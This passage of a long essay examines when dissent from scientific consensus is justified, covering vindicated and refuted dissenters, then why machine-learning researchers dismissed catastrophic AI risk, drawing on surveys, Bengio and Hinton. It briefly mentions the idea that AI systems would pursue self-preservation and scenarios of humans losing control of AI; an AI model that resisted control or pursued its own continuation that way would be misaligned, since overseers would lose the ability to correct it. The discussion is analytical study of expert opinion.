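Alexander's scores add up to three points out of ten. He gave a full point each to the physicist Hannes Alfvén, because colleagues ignored his ideas for thirty years, and to J Harlen Bretz, because geologists long rejected his claim that a colossal flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington. Alexander gave the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar half a point because, although Arthur Eddington attacked his work on collapsing stars, other leading physicists quietly supported him. Ernst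 Chladni, who argued that meteorites come from space, also got half a point, because most scientists accepted his view within about ten years.

The other examples on the list were weaker. Svante Arrhenius's examiners were unimpressed by his doctoral thesis, but top chemists were soon competing to work with him. Alexander found no sign that anyone had ridiculed Christian Doppler, and even according to the list, nobody had ridiculed Francis Crick and James Watson. Alexander estimated that acceptance took perhaps ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty. The ulcer case fits this estimate, but acceptance took longer for continental drift and childbed fever.

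This was a quick check, based largely on short biographies, and the list's compiler wrote a reply. Because the check covers only dissenters who eventually won, it can't show how many dissenters are right, and it would miss anyone whose correct idea nobody ever accepted.

Alexander used to share such lists. He changed his mind after repeatedly trying to defy a scientific consensus. Each time, he found that he was wrong, that he was only a few years ahead of most scientists, or that he had misunderstood what they believed. For instance, he had thought that scientists weren't taking irreproducible results seriously, but then a poll in *Nature* found that 90% of them considered the problem a crisis. He admits that his defense of consensus may be unfalsifiable, since he can count any past error as proof that science corrects itself and any current dispute as a correction in progress.

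### Dissenters who were wrong

Lists of vindicated scientists leave out people like Peter Duesberg. In 1987, Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, began arguing that HIV was harmless and didn't cause AIDS. He later blamed recreational drugs and AZT, the first drug for treating HIV. He had done important work on viruses that cause cancer in animals and was a member of the National Academy of Sciences, which made his credentials far stronger than Marshall's were in 1983.

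Duesberg also had an elaborate error theory. In his 1996 book *Inventing the AIDS Virus*, he argued that virus researchers had built careers on HIV after failing to find viruses behind most human cancers, and that drug companies and health agencies gained from the mistake. Parts of this were true, since HIV research attracted a lot of money and AZT was profitable.

But the first-order evidence was overwhelming. In 1995, Sarah Darby and colleagues published a study of British men with severe hemophilia, some of whom had caught HIV from contaminated blood products. Between 1985 and 1992, about 8 per 1,000 uninfected men died each year, the same rate as before the epidemic. Among infected men, the rate climbed to 81 per 1,000. Recreational drugs couldn't plausibly explain the difference, because the two groups differed mainly in which batches of blood products they had received. In 2000, South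 Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, put Duesberg on an advisory panel while his government was resisting the use of HIV drugs. Harvard researchers later estimated that the government's policies had caused more than 330,000 deaths.

In March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar of heavy water at room temperature. Their evidence was heat that they thought no chemical reaction could explain. If fusion had produced that much heat in the usual way, it should also have released enough radiation to kill them.

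Supporters of cold fusion had an explanation for the physicists' disbelief. Conventional fusion laboratories received hundreds of millions of dollars a year from the US government, and a cheap rival could have ended that funding. Eugene Mallove, a science writer who resigned from MIT's news office in 1991, accused fusion researchers there of manipulating their data. The researchers did have a financial motive, and it would have pushed them towards the error he alleged.

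The theory fails because people without this motive couldn't confirm the result either. Harwell, a British nuclear laboratory, got advice from Fleischmann and still found nothing. Other scientists were eager to find something. A team at Georgia Tech announced that it had detected neutrons, a sign of fusion, but withdrew the claim within days because it discovered that its detector was reacting to heat. In 2019, researchers funded by Google reported that several years of new experiments had produced no evidence of cold fusion.

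### How often does a consensus fail?

A better way to correct for selection is to start with a set of expert beliefs and count how many turn out to be wrong. Vinay Prasad and colleagues did something like this for medicine in *A Decade of Reversal* (2013). They found 363 articles in ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* that tested an established practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice turned out to be no better than what it had replaced, or worse. In 138 (38%), the results supported it, and the rest were inconclusive. The failures included routine hormone therapy for women after menopause, which doctors had hoped would prevent heart disease.

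The 40% failure rate comes from published tests, so it isn't the chance that a dietician's profession is wrong about chocolate. Researchers are more likely to test practices that they already doubt, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. Suppose researchers test one established practice in ten, and 40% of those fail, but only 5% of the rest would fail if tested. The overall failure rate is then 8.5%. Doctors also adopt many practices because they seem sensible, without believing that anyone has proved them. And ordinary trials, mostly run by doctors themselves, exposed these errors.

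In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers argues that a scientific claim will almost certainly last if at least 95% of the relevant scientists regard it as an established fact and those scientists form a large, international community with diverse perspectives. He knows of no claim that has met this standard and later turned out to be false.

None of the four famous cases clearly refutes Vickers. Almost all American geologists opposed Wegener, but geologists elsewhere were more divided. Many doctors thought the stomach was sterile, but few had looked, and researchers had been reporting bacteria there since the 19th century. Aerosol scientists didn't support the WHO's view of COVID-19. Semmelweis's opponents worked before medicine had the kind of large international research community Vickers has in mind.

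Critics of this kind of optimism about science can cite the ether, a substance thought to fill space and carry light waves. In the 1880s nearly all physicists believed in it, and Lord Kelvin said they were sure it was real. Vickers can answer that physics was then a small field, and he treats fundamental physics as especially vulnerable to this kind of mistake. But exceptions for fundamental physics and for communities that were too small or too uniform make his rule harder to refute.

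Kyle Stanford, another philosopher, argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that would later replace their own. If so, they may agree only because no one has thought of the better theory. Vickers's reply works best for claims that scientists can now check almost directly, such as that blood circulates or that the continents move, because it is hard to imagine a new theory that would show these to be false.

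His perfect record is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if historians had examined 30 such consensuses and found no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of finding none in 30. Most of these consensuses are also fairly recent, so there has been little time to overturn them. And historians have to guess whether 95% of past scientists agreed, because nobody surveyed them.

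Even so, the rule gives a dissenter useful questions to ask. The dieticians' 71% is far below Vickers's threshold, so his rule doesn't support their view even if he is right. Someone who disputes that humans are warming the planet faces about 97% agreement in a large international field. But the WHO's mistake shows the danger of applying the rule too quickly, because an outsider in March 2020 could easily have taken its announcement for the settled opinion of all the relevant scientists.

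### Did having an explanation set them apart?

The dissenters who were right and those who were wrong all had explanations for the experts' disbelief, or supporters who did.

| Dissenter | Explanation offered by the dissenter or supporters | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Wegener | Specialists neglected evidence from other fields | Fairly well, though they also had fair objections |
| Semmelweis | Colleagues were morally at fault | Partly, but his theory also lacked a mechanism |
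| Marshall | An "Acid Mafia" was defending its theory | Poorly, since the field followed the trials |
| Aerosol scientists | Health agencies were stuck on an old theory and feared the cost of change | Well for the old theory, less clearly for the cost |
| Duesberg | Careers and drug profits depended on HIV | Poorly, although the money was real |
| Fleischmann and Pons | Fusion laboratories were protecting their funding | Poorly, although the funding was real |

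Having an error theory, even a partly true one, therefore didn't separate the successful dissenters from the failed ones. Marshall was right about ulcers but mostly wrong about his opponents, while the supporters of cold fusion had correctly identified a conflict of interest. Six cases are too few for a reliable figure, but they fit the earlier calculation, in which an explanation barely raises the chance that a dissenter is right.

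The explanations that hold up best identify a specific mistake in how the experts read the evidence, such as Chapin's inference from close-range infection. Accusations about money and pride hold up less well. But an explanation as good as the one about Chapin takes a lot of historical work and is often unavailable when a dissenter needs it. Oreskes wrote decades after the dispute over continental drift had ended, and Jimenez and colleagues published their full history after the WHO had changed its position.

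The two groups did differ in how their claims fared when other people tested them. Each new trial strengthened the case for ulcer bacteria, while the evidence for cold fusion disappeared as the measurements improved. This difference is easy to see afterwards, and a dissenter can reveal it sooner by asking for a test.

In 1958 John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcers with a combination of antibiotics. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with nearly perfect results. A medical journal rejected his paper, and a disciplinary committee fined him. In 1967 he proposed a trial of 100 patients, half of them on his drug, but the authorities refused. Atwood thinks they probably treated him unfairly, but adds that Lykoudis couldn't show anyone the bacteria he was supposedly killing. Gorski quotes a colleague who says that "Being right in the hindsight of history is not enough"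 and that Lykoudis behaved just like the many quacks of his time.

Atwood compares Lykoudis to Nicholas Gonzalez, a New York doctor who treated pancreatic cancer with enzymes and coffee enemas. Like Lykoudis, Gonzalez had devoted patients and trouble with medical boards, and he spent years asking for a trial. When he got one, patients who chose his treatment lived for a median of 4.3 months, compared with 14 months for those who chose chemotherapy. A trial would probably have shown that Lykoudis was right, whether or not anyone could explain why other doctors had doubted him.

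## Why did many machine-learning researchers dismiss catastrophic AI risk?

Nobody can safely run a trial to find out whether advanced AI will cause human extinction, as someone could have done to find out whether Lykoudis's drug cured ulcers. In the 2010s, people who warned that AI might cause extinction, or that humans might permanently lose control of it, were often told that the experts weren't worried. Some replied with error theories about machine-learning researchers, who build systems that learn from data. But an error theory is useful only if the experts held the belief it explains, so the first step is to establish what these researchers thought.

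### What researchers said in public

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known dismissal. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, his answer on Quora, he compared worrying about "evil superintelligence" to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has landed there. He explained that AI was still very limited and that nearly all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples people have labeled.

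He said similar things for years. In 2015 he told Splinter that he saw no "realistic path" from the work of the time to the disasters people were predicting (*The case against killer robots*). At a conference in March 2016, he dismissed killer robots but expected robots to take people's jobs (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported his view that AI might take hundreds or thousands of years to become sentient, if it ever did.

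Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, was more guarded. A reader summarized one of his talks in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a 2015 online discussion ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI). According to the summary, LeCun said human-level AI was not near but would raise important issues once it was. He thought there was some risk, but less than the public believed, so people should discuss it without acting on it yet.

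They both forecast that advanced AI was a long way off and judged that nobody needed to do much about its dangers yet. Neither said that AI could never be dangerous. Their judgment about priorities could be wrong even if the forecast was right. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, made this point in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he suggested a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they got there.

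### What they said in surveys

Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, partly because some people were treating future progress in AI as science fiction (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Respondents gave about a one in three chance that highly capable AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. But two of the groups had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on building general AI, so they were hardly typical of machine-learning researchers.

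The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who were more typical of the field and had recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the group's surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023. In these surveys, "high-level machine intelligence" means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

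| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence is 50% likely | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance that its long-run effect is extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance that its long-run effect is extremely good | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

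In 2023, AI Impacts also asked some participants how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A different random group estimated the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, even though this narrower possibility can't be more likely than the broader one.

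The exact figures therefore mean little. People are also bad at expressing small probabilities as percentages. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute found that respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they gave a percentage, but about 750,000 times lower when they gave odds in the form "1 in X".

Critics object to survey questions about AI risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and that its questions hide how uncertain researchers are.

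There is also good evidence that the result wasn't caused by worried researchers being more likely to take part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had discussed the subject a few times at most, the median chance of extinction or similar was also 5%. These answers are weaker evidence about the risk itself, since someone who has never considered the question may write 5% because it seems like a suitably small number.

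### Was there a consensus?

There was no consensus that AI catastrophe was too unlikely to matter. In 2023, 58% of the participants gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave them at least 10%. Other surveys that Grace and colleagues cite found less concern. In one from 2019, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In another from 2022, language-technology researchers rejected, by 64% to 36%, the claim that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. That majority is well short of Frances's four to one.

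Researchers were closer to agreeing on priorities. AI Impacts gave survey participants a summary of Russell's argument that a very capable AI would carry out a request literally, even if that wasn't what people meant. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but participants didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Participants in 2016 had rated it less important and less urgent than those surveyed later.

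In 2023, 55% of the researchers also said that concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Since 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, at least 13% presumably held both views.

The forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* suggests a comparison with early 2020, when commentators who thought a devastating pandemic unlikely told readers not to panic, although even a 10% chance of one should have been the headline. Many machine-learning researchers may likewise have treated a small chance of extinction as a reason to reassure people.

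The public debate was misleading because Ng had a large audience, and a researcher who privately put the risk at 5% but said nothing appeared to agree with him. Researchers in the 2010s were close to a consensus that advanced AI was decades away and that its dangers could wait, and these are the beliefs an error theory has to explain.

### Had they heard the arguments?

Perhaps researchers were unconcerned because they didn't know the case for concern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by surveying 111 people, mostly academics, about 10% of those he had emailed. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Among other terms, he asked how well they knew "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such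 as preserving themselves. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

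That goes further than his data allow. Some of the people who knew these terms were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship program, who had presumably chosen the work because they were already worried. A rough reconstruction from his figures gives about 20 respondents who knew "scalable oversight", three of whom agreed about the off switch. The sample seems to have included seven safety researchers, none of whom agreed. If all seven knew the term, then three of the other 13 agreed, or 23%. In such a small group, the difference between 23% and 41% could easily be due to chance.

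The survey also included an experiment in which each participant read one of four passages, among them an essay by Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. But if most researchers had dismissed the risk only because nobody had explained it to them, a clear explanation should have changed their opinions more.

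In 2022, the researcher Vael Gates presented standard arguments for existential risk to about 100 AI experts and asked what they thought. Field transcribed 42 of these interviews and had an AI model extract the main objections. Experts replied, for example, that general AI was too far away to worry about, that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, or that we could turn them off. Some of these replies may be poor, but they are disagreements about AI, and ignorance of the arguments can't explain them, since the experts had just heard those arguments. When Field later put these three objections to his own participants, between 35% and 42% agreed with each.

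Gates also found that researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to more philosophical writing. Many of the early arguments came from philosophers, so the style of those arguments may have been a greater obstacle than their obscurity.

The strongest evidence against the theory that unfamiliarity made people complacent comes from AI Impacts. People who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of the risk as everyone else. If the theory were right, their estimates should have been lower.

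### Were they thinking of evil robots?

Researchers may also have rejected a different claim from the one the more careful critics were making. Ng spoke of "evil AI killer robots" and said there was no clear path to sentient AI. But Russell argued that a system could do great harm by competently pursuing a goal that its designers had specified badly, which requires neither malice nor consciousness.

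Researchers still made this substitution years later. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one of Field's participants described the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. A respondent to O'Donovan and colleagues was worried about how people use much stupider AI, not about a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000.

If this theory is right, researchers should show more concern when nobody mentions robots, and the AI Impacts surveys fit that prediction. But those surveys were also anonymous, and their participants were not the people who gave interviews. A better test would describe the same danger to two random groups of researchers and mention the films to only one group.

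Framing also can't fully explain Ng's position. A separate reason he wasn't worried was that the AI of the time was very limited, and that reason applies to a badly specified goal as much as to an evil robot.

### Did the idea threaten their life's work?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell sorted his colleagues' objections into denials that the problem was real, reasons for not working on it, and overly simple solutions. He thought some of the denials were wishful thinking. It would be natural for people to resist the idea that success in their field could be a disaster.

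The best evidence for this comes from Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he describes reading Russell's book before it came out in 2019. He understood the argument intellectually but had "not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He still felt good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He writes that it is painful to think one may have contributed to something very destructive, and that people tend to brush such thoughts aside or look for reassuring arguments.

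Experts rarely offer an error theory about themselves. But Bengio was describing his earlier self, with whom he now disagreed, and people find bias much more readily in those they disagree with than in their own current views. He acknowledges that biases are probably still affecting his thinking.

If this theory were true of the whole field, researchers with more to lose should worry less, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely researchers thought extremely bad outcomes were. One could reply that graduate students are just as attached to their future careers, but that would make the theory harder to test. Even if Bengio is right about himself, his account doesn't show what influenced thousands of other researchers.

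### Hype, smoke and embarrassment

AI researchers had good reason to distrust exciting forecasts. The field went through "AI winters" in the 1970s and late 1980s, when funding collapsed after researchers promised too much. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) thought that bad feelings from this history made it hard for respectable scientists to say that powerful AI might be near.

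It isn't clear that this distrust was a bias, because someone who has watched confident forecasts fail for decades has some reason to doubt the next one. The distrust is an error only if stronger evidence for a forecast would not reduce it.

Yudkowsky's main explanation was fear of looking foolish. He cites a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks people in such groups try to look calm while they check how others react, so everyone appears calm. A fire alarm works because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expected that no advance in AI would serve as such an alarm, because people could always dispute what it meant.

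Yudkowsky also described a conference panel at which famous AI researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than before. One said that AI wouldn't reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences where a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confident talk hadn't come from any model of future progress.

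The story doesn't quite support this. The prediction about Winograd schemas held, though a system reached 90% soon afterward, in 2019. People can also reasonably be more confident about a broad claim than about a list of particular feats, just as someone can be sure that a company won't go bankrupt this year without knowing its profits.

He has a stronger argument about forecasts. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later he flew. People had also said "fifty years" when it really was decades away. If experts say this whenever they can't yet see how to do something, their forecast is almost no evidence of how far away it is. But AI researchers' forecasts have not been that rigid. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The large drop came only after OpenAI released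 its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, so the forecasts did respond to events, but late.

Fear of embarrassment explains why researchers who were somewhat worried said nothing, but not why they also gave distant dates in an anonymous survey.

### Or were they right at the time?

The researchers may have made no error that needs explaining. In 2015, the best AI systems could recognize objects in pictures and transcribe speech, but they couldn't hold a sensible conversation or write a working program of any length. A researcher who expected human-level AI to take decades made a reasonable guess from the evidence.

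Later events don't show that the guess was unreasonable. Suppose a researcher in 2015 gave a 10% chance that existing methods would lead to human-level AI within 20 years. Suppose also that a system as good as GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model of 2023) was nine times as likely to appear by 2023 if those methods would succeed as if they would not. Seeing GPT-4 should then have raised the researcher's estimate to 50%. Both estimates could be reasonable given the evidence at the time, and the researcher need not have been biased in 2015.

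Bengio gives a similar defense of postponing safety work. He and his colleagues expected human-level AI to be very different from the systems they were building, and it is hard to design safety measures for an unknown machine. This is a better argument than the comparison with Mars, and it was only partly wrong. He now thinks the big recent advances probably came from more computing power and training, with little change in the basic design. That suggests earlier safety research on neural networks would have been more useful than he expected.

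But a distant danger may still call for early work. Yudkowsky repeats an example of Russell's in which astronomers learn that aliens will land in thirty years. Nobody would put off thinking about the landing because thirty years is a long time. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 5% needed a reason to think early work would be useless, and a distant date alone wasn't one. The rival explanation therefore supports researchers' forecasts better than their priorities.

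Some of the disagreement is also about machine learning itself. Only 27% of Field's participants thought that existing methods could produce general AI, and safety researchers were much more likely than the others to think so. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI society, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to be enough for general AI. Researchers know a great deal about these methods, but they are not experts in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues point out.

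### What changed Bengio's and Hinton's minds?

Bengio changed his mind about catastrophic risk in the months after ChatGPT appeared. He first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed, and when GPT-4 followed he saw clear progress in reasoning. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and he now put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. His career and reputation still depended on neural networks as much as before. If he had changed his mind because he became less biased, he might have done so when he read Russell's argument in 2019, or when he had less to lose.

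The timing therefore suggests that new capabilities changed his forecast. Bias may explain why the rest of his change of mind took longer. He told TIME that his first reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral", and it took him the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust. Bias may also explain why Russell's book affected his work so little, though thinking the danger was a century away would have had the same effect.

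Hinton fits the theory about life's work even less well, because he thought his work might end badly and kept doing it anyway. In a 2015 conversation reported by the *New Yorker*, he told Nick Bostrom that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070 and was not hopeful about what it would do. He expected governments to use it to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he continued, Hinton said that the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

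In 2023 Hinton left Google and began warning the public about AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. According to Bengio, Hinton also argued that digital minds have an advantage over brains even if both learn by the same principles, because computers can copy what they have learned to each other. Human speech conveys only about 39 bits per second. These facts about computers were available years earlier, so not all of his reasons were new evidence. But he had explained his earlier lack of urgency by the long wait he expected, and that expectation had changed.

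LeCun had a similar career and saw the same systems, but Field reports that in 2023 he put the chance of catastrophe below 1%. Someone who believes that researchers dismissed the risk to protect their life's work can say that LeCun is still doing so, while LeCun could say that the other two overreacted to a chatbot. Three cases are too few to settle which is right, especially as newspapers pay more attention to a scientist who changes his mind than to one who doesn't.

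Between 2022 and 2023, while Bengio and Hinton were becoming alarmed, the date by which researchers in the surveys expected high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer. But their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Support for safety research rose most between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT. Most researchers seem to have accepted that powerful AI was closer without concluding that it was more dangerous.

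### Scoring the explanations

The table applies the six tests of an error theory to the five explanations. The dissenters here are the people who warned of catastrophe.

| Explanation | Separate evidence | Strong enough | Right direction | Pattern in the field | Spares the dissenters | Refutable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar arguments | Pass | Fail | Pass | Unclear | Pass | Pass |
| Evil robots | Pass | Unclear | Pass | Unclear | Unclear | Pass |
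| Threat to life's work | Weak | Unclear | Pass | Fail | Unclear | Unclear |
| Past hype | Pass | Unclear | Pass | Unclear | Pass | Pass |
| Fear of looking foolish | Weak | Only for silence | Pass | Unclear | Unclear | Pass |

All five factors would make researchers underrate the danger, so the direction of the error doesn't help anyone choose between them. Unfamiliarity has the most data behind it, but its measured effect is too weak to explain the dismissal. The theory about evil robots is promising because a cheap experiment could test it. Several entries for the dissenters are unclear because films can frighten people as well as make a danger look silly, and people who warn of catastrophe also have careers and friends to consider.

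Each of the five explanations could also apply to some of the researchers. That is probably closer to the truth than any single explanation, but a mixture of five causes can easily fit almost any pattern of opinion.

### Where opinion stands in 2026

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still uses the 2023 survey as its benchmark for researchers' opinions. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. Newer surveys asked different questions, and their results seem to conflict.

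O'Donovan and colleagues analyzed answers from 4,260 researchers, collected in the summer of 2024. When asked for their single biggest worry about AI, only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use, the most common answer. Most (87%) said the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts surveys, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about fraud, which is already happening. The answers analyzed came from about 4% of those invited. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey.

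A panel of 272 experts polled in late 2025 was more pessimistic. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if developers and governments carried on as usual. But "catastrophic" could mean $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction.

Experts also disagree about how fast AI will advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave a 30% chance.

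Public warnings became much more common in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, fear of looking foolish was still keeping people quiet, at least at the companies he knew.

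Others then spoke up. The safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

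These individuals chose to speak, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating such figures. Estimates also depend heavily on who takes part. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023.

AI researchers seem to have become more supportive of slowing AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of researchers said a slower pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.

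Even a large change in researchers' opinions wouldn't show that the early warnings were correct. Some researchers may have become worried because Hinton and Bengio did, in which case their opinions add little to the evidence from those two. Once most of their colleagues are alarmed, fear of looking foolish can also discourage researchers from expressing doubts about the risk. The new evidence bears mainly on how soon powerful AI will arrive. The progress in reasoning that impressed Bengio is a good reason to doubt that human-level AI is a century away, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people will be able to control it.

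## Do similar explanations count against those who warn of AI catastrophe?

Skeptics have error theories about the people who warn of AI catastrophe. They say that safety researchers were convinced before they entered the field, depend on the same few funders, mostly talk to each other, or work for companies that gain from fear. Some add that the idea is religion or science fiction in a new form. If these explanations are as good as the ones about machine-learning researchers, a safety researcher's warning may be no better evidence than Andrew Ng's dismissal.

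### Who goes into AI safety?

Someone who thinks advanced AI will be harmless is unlikely to spend a career trying to make it safe. Safety researchers' agreement that it is dangerous may therefore reflect who chooses to enter the field, as may the theism of philosophers of religion, many of whom were Christians before they took up the subject.

The economist Philip Trammell described a similar filter in a 2019 blog post. As an invented example, suppose the case for alarm has five steps, and at each step 40% of the remaining readers are unconvinced and stop. Of 1,000 people who begin, 78 finish. Anyone who consulted only the people who know the whole argument would find that they all accept it, although 922 others had rejected it. A bad argument could produce the same unanimity, so it would be more useful to know how many people stopped and why.

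Selection probably helps explain why many safety researchers give figures like 25% or 50%. It doesn't explain why Hinton and Bengio became alarmed after decades of building neural networks, or why researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines still gave a median of 5%. Selection also affects the other side, because people who expect AI to kill everyone have a good reason not to take a job building it.

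### Funders and closed communities

Much of the early money for AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The philosopher David Thorstad examines the movement's funding, publishing habits and deference to authority in a series of essays (Thorstad 2023, *Epistemics*).

Money can distort research even if nobody lies. It can pay for institutes at famous universities that make a subject look more respectable, and it can draw scholars away from topics they would have chosen. Funders may also unintentionally reward work that agrees with them. In 2022 the Future Fund, a foundation connected with the movement, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments about the future of AI. But a skeptic could have won, because the fund wanted arguments that would change its estimates in either direction.

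People worried about AI before there was money for studying its risks. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage, and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really want. Like Arrhenius's work on carbon dioxide, these warnings show that people could reach the idea without a grant to protect. But grants may still have affected how many people hold it now, or how strongly.

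Critics also complain that much of the case for alarm appeared on blogs and forums, where any reviewers often share the writer's outlook. Weak review can explain why mistakes survive, but not why they would all exaggerate the danger, since forums can publish careless reassurances just as easily. Critics need another factor, such as funders' preferences, to explain the direction of the error.

Thorstad argues that effective altruists often make extraordinary claims on thin evidence. His examples include Yudkowsky's confidence about the Bank of Japan and a post in which Robin Hanson gave substantial weight to the idea that some UFOs are real devices built by secret groups on Earth or beyond it. Thorstad could find no argument in the post for dismissing the usual explanation, that the observers made mistakes. But Hanson is also one of the best-known critics of Yudkowsky's views on AI. If the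 example discredits how this circle of writers reasons, it counts against Hanson as well as the people he disagrees with.

Thorstad asks whether we have the extraordinary evidence needed to support the claim that humanity faces a very high risk of extinction. The question is fair, but people disagree about whether the claim is extraordinary when the risk comes from machines more capable than humans. A critic who assumes it is extraordinary has taken a side in that dispute.

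A related complaint is that effective altruists reject too many mainstream views at once. The stock market is often wrong, but few investors beat it, and someone who bets against it on everything can't research each bet properly. Critics also say that many effective altruists have never heard the case that current AI methods won't lead to general AI, but some have. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting general AI soon, has given a 30% or 40% chance that the current approach will peter out within a few years.

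### Do AI companies gain from fear?

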